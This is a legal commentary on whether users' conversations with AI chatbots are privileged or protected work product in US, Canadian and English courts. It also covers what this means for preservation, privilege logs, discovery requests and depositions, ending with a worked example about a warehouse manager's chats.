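Sir Colin Birss, who heads the Chancery Division of the High Court, discussed the problem more fully in a speech on April 22, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary as *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026). He had asked ChatGPT whether he could sue a builder who broke his window. It explained negligence, contract and the small claims procedure, then asked for more facts to judge the strength of his case. Birss said that privilege would have covered the whole exchange if the adviser had been a lawyer.

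He took no position on whether privilege should extend to chatbots, but anyone arguing that it should would have to overcome *Prudential*. In that 2013 case, the UK Supreme Court refused to extend the privilege for legal advice to tax advice from accountants. The courts had earlier refused to extend it to patent agents, and Parliament had to change the law to include them. If judges would not protect advice from a qualified accountant, they are unlikely to protect the same advice from ChatGPT without legislation.

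Birss quoted the tribunal's remark and thought that, on the current approach, conversations with public AI systems do not appear to be confidential. But he added that there might be "more to be said about the precise factual position", which leaves room for a court to look at a provider's terms. He was less worried about lawyers who use a secure AI system to help advise a client. Lawyers have always consulted textbooks without endangering privilege, and he found it hard to see why using such a system should be different.

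### Heppner's reports in an English court

English law has a separate litigation privilege. As in Canada, it depends on the material's dominant purpose and applies even if no lawyer requested the material. Mondaq's *New York court finds client chats with generative AI tool Claude* quotes the Court of Appeal's statement in *Al Sadeq v Dechert* (2024) that this privilege "is also enjoyed by a person acting without a lawyer". It concludes that an English court might have protected Heppner's documents if it found them confidential. The criminal investigation would not in itself prevent this, since the Court of Appeal accepted in *SFO v ENRC* (2018) that a company under investigation could claim litigation privilege before it was charged.

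Heppner might also be able to claim legal advice privilege. In a case unrelated to AI, the High Court judge Simon Picken held that this privilege covers documents that a client creates for the dominant purpose of seeking legal advice, even if they never reach a lawyer. Mondaq's *High Court finds legal advice privilege is not limited to lawyer-client communications* explains that the case concerned documents inside an organization. The same principle should apply to one man preparing to see his lawyers, which is almost exactly what Heppner's lawyers said he was doing. However, Kallarackel's *English High Court rules intra-client documents can attract privilege* notes that the ruling is subject to appeal.

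The table compares Rakoff's work product ruling with litigation privilege in the other two countries.

| Question | *Heppner* | Canada | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a lawyer have to make or request the material? | Yes | No | No |
| How closely must it be tied to litigation? | Rakoff assumed this in Heppner's favor | Litigation must be the dominant purpose | Litigation must be the dominant purpose |
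| Does it have to be confidential? | Undecided | Generally no | Yes |
| Does protection end with the litigation? | Undecided | Yes, once related cases also end | Generally no |

Confidentiality would therefore probably decide the case in England, whichever privilege Heppner claimed. If the judge adopted the tribunal's remark, Heppner would lose because the reports would be in the public domain and so could not be confidential. If the judge examined the evidence instead, prosecutors would have to rely on what Anthropic's policy allowed it to do with the reports. Heppner could answer that agents had found them in his home and that nobody had shown they were available anywhere else.

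## What the rulings change in the conduct of a lawsuit

No appeals court appears to have ruled on any of these questions yet, but lawyers have to advise their clients now. Law firms have published much advice since February 2026, and they often present a judge's holding, a passing remark and their own guess with equal confidence. A client who buys an enterprise tool because of *Heppner* is relying on an inference. Deleting old chats in response to the ruling may violate the duty to preserve evidence, which existed long before *Heppner*.

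### The first meeting with a client

Most people who ask a chatbot about a problem at work or with a supplier do not yet expect a lawsuit. Susskind (2026), in *Discoverability of AI Data*, therefore advises Nevada lawyers to discuss AI with clients before a dispute rather than after a discovery request. Her advice also covers notetakers and drafting assistants, which sometimes run in the background. A client may remember asking ChatGPT about his contract but forget that an AI notetaker transcribed his call with the lawyer.

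At the first meeting, a lawyer can ask which tools the client has used, on whose accounts, and what he pasted into them. She should also ask whether anyone else used a chatbot for him, since the Massachusetts court made Shealy hand over material from his girlfriend.

The basic warning is that a consumer chatbot is not a lawyer and that the other side may read the conversation. This warning rests on Rakoff's holding, which rejected Heppner's privilege claim on that ground. The warning against pasting a lawyer's email into a chatbot has weaker legal support, because it comes from a footnote in which Rakoff answered a point the defense had barely argued. Clients should still follow it, because they can ask the lawyer what the email means, and pasting it could expose the advice itself.

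Warning a client that his chats may become evidence may prompt him to delete them, so the lawyer has to tell him in the same conversation to keep the existing chats. A complete ban on chatbots is unlikely to work with a client who uses one every day. Spencer Fane suggests telling clients at the outset which tools they may use for the case, with which settings and which materials.

### A written request from counsel

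Many firms advise lawyers to document any request that a client use AI. Morrison Foerster's *Privilege in the Age of AI* calls counsel's direction critical, while Kirkland & Ellis' *Two Federal Courts Chart Diverging Paths on the Discoverability of LLM Interactions* only raises the question of whether AI use should take place under counsel's direction.

Kirkland & Ellis is right to be cautious about attorney-client privilege, where the advice rests on Rakoff's passing remark that Claude might have acted as a lawyer's agent. The advice has a firmer basis for work product. Rakoff denied that protection partly because no lawyer had asked for the reports. He did not hold that a request would have been enough, but the Second Circuit's test expressly covers material prepared at a lawyer's request.

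Suppose a lawyer needs to know how often a client's delivery vans broke down. Before the client uses an AI tool, she emails him to ask for a timeline based on the repair invoices. She tells him which account to use, explains that she needs the timeline to advise him on a customer's claim, and asks him to send the result only to her. Nelson Mullins recommends keeping a record of who directed the work, why, and under what terms the tool operated. The email records who directed the work and why, and she can save the terms separately.

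She could also write the prompts herself. She could then argue under *Tremblay* that they are opinion work product because they reflect her own thinking.

Bloomberg Law warns that adding a label afterwards will not protect a client's own research, which is surely right. It also says that the attorney must direct every step. *Kovel* did not require that much, because Friendly accepted that a client could talk to the accountant without the lawyer present.

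Even a real request from counsel may not be enough to make prompts and outputs privileged. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York, the company claimed privilege for a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs. According to HaystackID's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*, OpenAI argued that its in-house counsel had advised employees to work together on copyright compliance, and that employees and counsel had then generated the prompts. In October 2025 the court held that the spreadsheet was not privileged. According to Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, the reasons were that it had no privilege label, no entries from counsel and no legal advice. The court relied on an older decision that a lawyer's recommendation does not make a business or technical document privileged.

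In *Heppner*, Rakoff cited the same October ruling for the point that two non-attorneys can't create privilege by discussing legal issues. A lawyer who sends every employee a standing instruction to "use AI for legal questions" would probably have no more success claiming privilege than OpenAI did. The instruction should concern something the lawyer needs in order to give advice.

In a civil court that follows *Warner*, a party can claim work product protection for its AI chats even if no lawyer asked for them. Lawyers there can still make that request as a precaution, but they should not concede that a client's earlier chats lack protection merely because no one requested them.

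### What an enterprise tool can and cannot do

In February, Morgan Lewis wrote that early decisions suggest more protection for enterprise tools used at counsel's direction. This is an inference, because both Heppner and Warner used a chatbot without counsel's direction and neither judge considered an enterprise contract. It is reasonable for attorney-client privilege, as Rakoff based his confidentiality finding largely on Anthropic's consumer terms. The inference is much weaker for work product, since Patti did not consider OpenAI's terms in finding no waiver.

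The advice is better supported when the client wants to upload the other side's confidential documents. Dominguez Braswell's order in *Morgan* requires a contract with specific terms for such uploads, and other protective orders set their own conditions.

Nelson Mullins points out that an "enterprise" label does not guarantee any particular terms. The firm recommends checking that the terms bar the provider from training on the data, let the customer control retention and deletion, and limit who else can see the data. It would accept an exception for disclosure under legal process, with notice to the customer where the law permits. In a July article about chatbots in litigation, Spencer Fane says a company should also document a tool's confidentiality terms in advance. It is unclear which version of Anthropic's terms applied to the chats in *Heppner*, and a saved copy of the terms and a dated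 chat would have settled the question.

But having an enterprise contract does not mean that a lawyer was involved, and Heppner's reports would still have lacked a lawyer's involvement under one. Morrison Foerster acknowledges that contractual safeguards alone are unlikely to be enough.

McDermott's *Lessons from United States v. Heppner* gives the example of a lawyer who invites a client into the lawyer's own enterprise tool. This addresses both the contract and the lawyer's involvement, and it keeps case preparation separate from the client's everyday and business questions. The arrangement could still fail if the client uses the account for ordinary business. An employee with a personal legal problem has a different reason to avoid the company's tool, because her employer may be able to read what she types.

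### Lawyers' own duty of confidentiality

Lawyers have to consider a tool's terms even if they disagree with Rakoff about confidentiality. Their professional rules require them to protect information about a client's case, whether or not privilege covers it. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association told lawyers to understand the terms and privacy policy of any generative AI tool they use. It also advised them to get a client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a tool that learns from what users type. A general sentence in the engagement letter is not enough to establish informed consent.

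The opinion gives lawyers a better reason than either February ruling to choose an enterprise account that does not train on conversations over a consumer account that does. But it is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. It also applies to lawyers, not their clients, so Heppner violated no ethical duty by using Claude.

A client does not automatically lose his privilege when his lawyer breaches this duty, because the privilege belongs to the client. Bloomberg Government's *Client’s AI Chats Aren’t Privileged. What’s the Rule for Counsel?* warns that a lawyer who uses AI carelessly could lose both the criminal case and a malpractice suit brought by the client. That warning is also an inference, because *Heppner* concerned only what a client did on his own.

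### The arrangement no court has tested

Firms most often recommend that a represented party use an enterprise tool at counsel's direction. No court appears to have ruled on this arrangement. National Law Review calls it the most important scenario and describes it as unresolved.

OpenAI's spreadsheet is probably the closest precedent, but it is not very close. OpenAI was prompting its own product, and the court found that the result contained no legal advice. The researcher in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell* used an enterprise service with great care, but the judges applied the rules on expert witnesses.

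A party who followed the advice would have a strong work product claim under either February ruling. Her privilege claim would be less certain. A good contract would answer Rakoff's concern about confidentiality, and the lawyer's request would bring her within his remark about *Kovel*. But a judge applying *Kovel* might still doubt that the lawyer needed the tool's help, especially if the lawyer could have read the repair invoices in an hour.

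### Preserving chats before they disappear

Anyone who reasonably anticipates a lawsuit has to keep relevant evidence, including chats with AI. This duty does not come from *Heppner* or *Warner*. Kilpatrick finds that courts apply Rule 37(e), which covers lost electronic information, to AI prompts and outputs as they do to other electronic records.

Work product protection and the duty to preserve evidence both depend on whether a party anticipated litigation. If a party tells the judge that she wrote a chat on May 2 because she expected a lawsuit, she will struggle to explain why she deleted other relevant chats on May 3. She has to keep protected conversations too, because the judge may need to read them to decide whether the protection applies.

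Lawyers usually carry out this duty by sending a preservation notice, often called a litigation hold, to everyone likely to have relevant material. Kilpatrick wants the notice to name AI tools, to cover prompts, outputs and logs, and to tell people to turn off automatic deletion. Users of public tools should export their conversations, while a company can change the retention settings on its own systems. Faegre Drinker's *Your Next Litigation Hold Should Cover AI Chat Logs* (2026) recommends adding AI to the scripts lawyers use to interview employees about their records. Minerva26 reports that nobody kept a complete record of the prompts in the case against Shell, so lawyers should give expert witnesses the same instructions.

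A preservation notice can fail because someone trusts a setting without checking it. In the OpenAI litigation, in-house counsel at the *New York Times* ordered the preservation of logs from ChatExplorer, an internal tool that used OpenAI's models. The employee responsible thought the system already kept them for a year, but according to Kilpatrick, it kept them for only 90 days. The newspaper avoided sanctions because the court found the logs irrelevant to the case, so the judge did not have to decide whether the mistake was reasonable.

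People may also ignore a notice. *From Signal to ChatGPT* (Stuhlmiller and Guarnera, 2026) describes a Delaware lawsuit over the sale of World Wrestling Entertainment. Controlling stockholder Vince McMahon and others set the messaging app Signal to delete their messages after hours or days, even though the company's lawyers had told them to preserve them. The court found them reckless and presumed that certain facts were true unless the defendants could rebut them with clear and convincing evidence. Under Rule 37(e), recklessness would not be enough for the harshest penalties.

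Courts have also begun to consider the deletion of chatbot logs. In *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, decided in March 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery examined a chief executive's use of ChatGPT to plan what he called a takeover, and scrutinized his deletion of particular logs. Stuhlmiller and Guarnera do not report a sanction for the deletion. In May, a federal court in Alabama sanctioned a lawyer in *Miller v. Regions Bank* for deleting his logs. Exterro's *Digital Cover-Up Triggers Career-Altering Sanctions for Deleting ChatGPT Account Logs* reports that he did so to hide invented citations, and that the penalties included a suspension. His conduct was much worse than a client's failure to change a setting.

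It is still unclear how much a careful party has to do to preserve AI conversations. In August 2026, Subject to Inquiry's *New Frontiers in Spoliation* observed that courts did not yet appear to have considered which preservation steps are reasonable for AI. The hardest problem may be personal accounts. A company with a contractual right to export data from its AI provider probably has to preserve that data, but it may have no such right over an employee's own ChatGPT account. It can at least ask the employee to export the relevant conversations.

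Spencer Fane also warns companies against keeping every prompt forever, because opponents can search whatever they keep. A company may delete old chats on a regular schedule before any duty to preserve them arises, but once it expects a lawsuit, it has to stop deleting relevant material.

### Describing a chat in a privilege log

A party who withholds chats should expect to list them in a privilege log. The general duty to identify withheld documents comes from Rule 26(b)(5)(A) rather than the AI cases. The log must let the other side assess the privilege claim without revealing the protected content. Patti refused to make Warner prepare one, but the defendants' late motion and sweeping request may have helped Warner. In *Fontainebleau*, Boteach had to support his claims document by document.

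Morrison Foerster recommends that privilege log descriptions of AI outputs mention counsel's involvement and the litigation purpose. The recommendation is an inference from Heppner's failed privilege claim. His log could not have mentioned a lawyer's request, however it was worded, because no lawyer had made one.

For the client with the delivery vans, an honest entry could read: "June 4, timeline of van repairs, prepared by client at counsel's written request for advice on customer's claim." If he had made the timeline on his own, his lawyer should say so and claim work product protection for a party's own preparation. She could add the date of the customer's letter to show why he expected a lawsuit. Inventing a request from counsel would be dishonest, and the lie could come out as soon as someone asked the client about it under oath.

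An entry can also give too much detail. Describing a chat as "whether we can blame the mechanic" reveals the theory that the party wants to protect. A description such as "possible defenses" is usually enough.

### Asking for an opponent's AI use

Eighteen days after discovery closed, Gilbarco asked for everything about Warner's use of AI in her lawsuit and got none of it. A narrower request made before the close of discovery would have a better chance of succeeding.

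Spencer Fane advises requesting information that the protection doesn't cover, such as which of the other side's documents a litigant uploaded to a chatbot. Court orders support this advice. Dominguez Braswell made Morgan name any tool he had used with confidential information, and Dorfman ordered Tate Group to identify the discovery documents that Tate had given ChatGPT. But an opponent may reasonably resist providing a list like Tate Group's, because it can reveal strategy.

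An opposing party often has a better chance of obtaining chats from before the dispute. If Warner had asked ChatGPT about a bad performance review long before she thought of suing, work product protection would not have covered the exchange. Gilbarco could have asked for conversations about her job performance during a specified period. No judge approved such a request in *Warner*, but it follows from the limits of Rule 26(b)(3), and Boteach had to produce some of his chats about the hotel.

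A court can refuse a request even for unprotected chats if they would add little of value. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted all of the *New York Times*' ChatExplorer logs. Susskind reports that the newspaper would have had to review more than 80,000 entries. The court estimated that this would take over 1,300 hours and thought that checking for privileged material alone could cost more than $1 million. It refused the request because the logs had little to do with the main issue in the case. But it ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, because these were relevant to the claims against OpenAI.

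A party that uses part of a chat may have to produce more of it. In *T.B. v. Big Brothers Big Sisters of New York City*, a lawyer disclosed part of a ChatGPT transcript, and in August 2025 a New York state court ordered production of the full transcript behind the summary he had used. Kilpatrick also describes a limit on this kind of waiver. In the music publishers' case against Anthropic, the judge found that the publishers had waived protection for prompts from an investigation conducted after they sued, because they planned to have witnesses testify about it. She did not order them to produce prompts from an investigation before the lawsuit, because Anthropic could question the witnesses effectively using its statistics.

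Lawyers who make these requests should expect to receive them too. Bloomberg Government predicts that courts will want both sides to raise AI at the planning conference that Rule 26(f) requires early in a case. Agreeing early on which tools, dates and records matter would cost less than a later motion. The agreement could also cover the lawyers' own use of AI.

### Questions at a deposition

Patti criticized the defendants for spending too much of Warner's deposition on AI. His comment suggests that a lawyer should know why she is asking about AI, but because it appears in a footnote about relevance, it does not create a rule against such questions.

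Questions about conduct are the safest. A lawyer can ask which tool the witness used with confidential documents, whether she uploaded any, and whether she has deleted conversations since learning of the dispute. Tillman's answers about his use of ChatGPT helped Airbnb discover that an AI tool had examined a confidential report. A question such as "What did you ask ChatGPT about the weaknesses in your case?" is directly about litigation strategy, and the witness's lawyer would probably tell her not to answer it. She still has to answer questions about the facts, even if she has discussed them with ChatGPT.

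If a witness prepares to testify by reading a chatbot's summary of the events, the other side may ask to see it. Federal Rule of Evidence 612 allows a judge to order disclosure of a document that a witness used to refresh her memory before testifying, if justice requires it. A lawyer can reduce this risk by having the witness review the original emails instead. None of the AI rulings decided whether Rule 612 applies to a chatbot's summary, so this is an inference from the rule.

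### One manager, three conversations

A warehouse manager wants to dismiss a forklift driver who has missed six shifts. The driver has also complained about safety. On March 3 she asks ChatGPT, on her personal consumer account, whether she can dismiss him. A week later she dismisses him. On April 14 his lawyer sends the company a letter demanding $85,000 and threatening to sue for retaliation. The next day, without telling anyone, she asks ChatGPT how the company could defend itself.

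The company's lawyer learns of the letter and emails her on April 22. He asks her to use the company's enterprise tool to make a timeline of the driver's absences and warnings, so that he can advise the company on whether to settle. The tool's contract forbids training on the data and restricts disclosure. The driver then sues the company in federal court and demands all three conversations.

| Conversation | Court that follows *Heppner* | Court that follows *Warner* |
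|---|---|---|
| March 3: whether to dismiss the driver | Produce | Produce |
| April 15: how to defend the company | Produce | Probably withhold as work product |
| April 22: timeline for the company's lawyer | Probably withhold as work product; privilege is possible | Withhold as work product; privilege is undecided |

The March conversation was about running the warehouse. The manager had to decide what to do about the driver whether or not the driver might sue, so neither protection applies. Patti's finding that Warner's AI use was irrelevant would not help keep this chat from the driver, because it may show whether the safety complaint influenced the dismissal. The driver probably wants this chat more than the other two.

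On April 15 the manager was preparing for a threatened lawsuit, but no lawyer had asked her to. The company would lose under Rakoff's approach. Under Patti's, it could claim that its manager had prepared the material as its representative, and her use of a consumer tool would not waive the protection. A judge who thought *Warner* applied only to people without lawyers might still order the company to produce the material. The company's claim would also be weaker if she had been trying to save her own job.

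The April 22 timeline is the easiest to protect because the lawyer requested it. The company still has to produce the attendance records and written warnings that she used, and the driver can question her about them. If she added a question about hiring his replacement, the company would probably have to produce that part. No court has decided whether privilege also covers her exchange with the tool.

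The company may have trouble preserving or producing the chats on her personal account. If it cannot require her to hand them over, the driver can subpoena her. Because the April 14 letter clearly triggered the company's duty to preserve evidence, the lawyer should have asked about chatbots that day.

Suppose she had deleted the March conversation on March 20, before anyone expected a lawsuit. Subject to Inquiry notes that OpenAI removes a conversation from its systems within 30 days of a deletion request, so a copy might have survived until April 19. It would probably have been gone by April 22, when the lawyer wrote to her. If she had instead deleted the conversation on April 15, after learning of the demand, the driver could have asked for sanctions.
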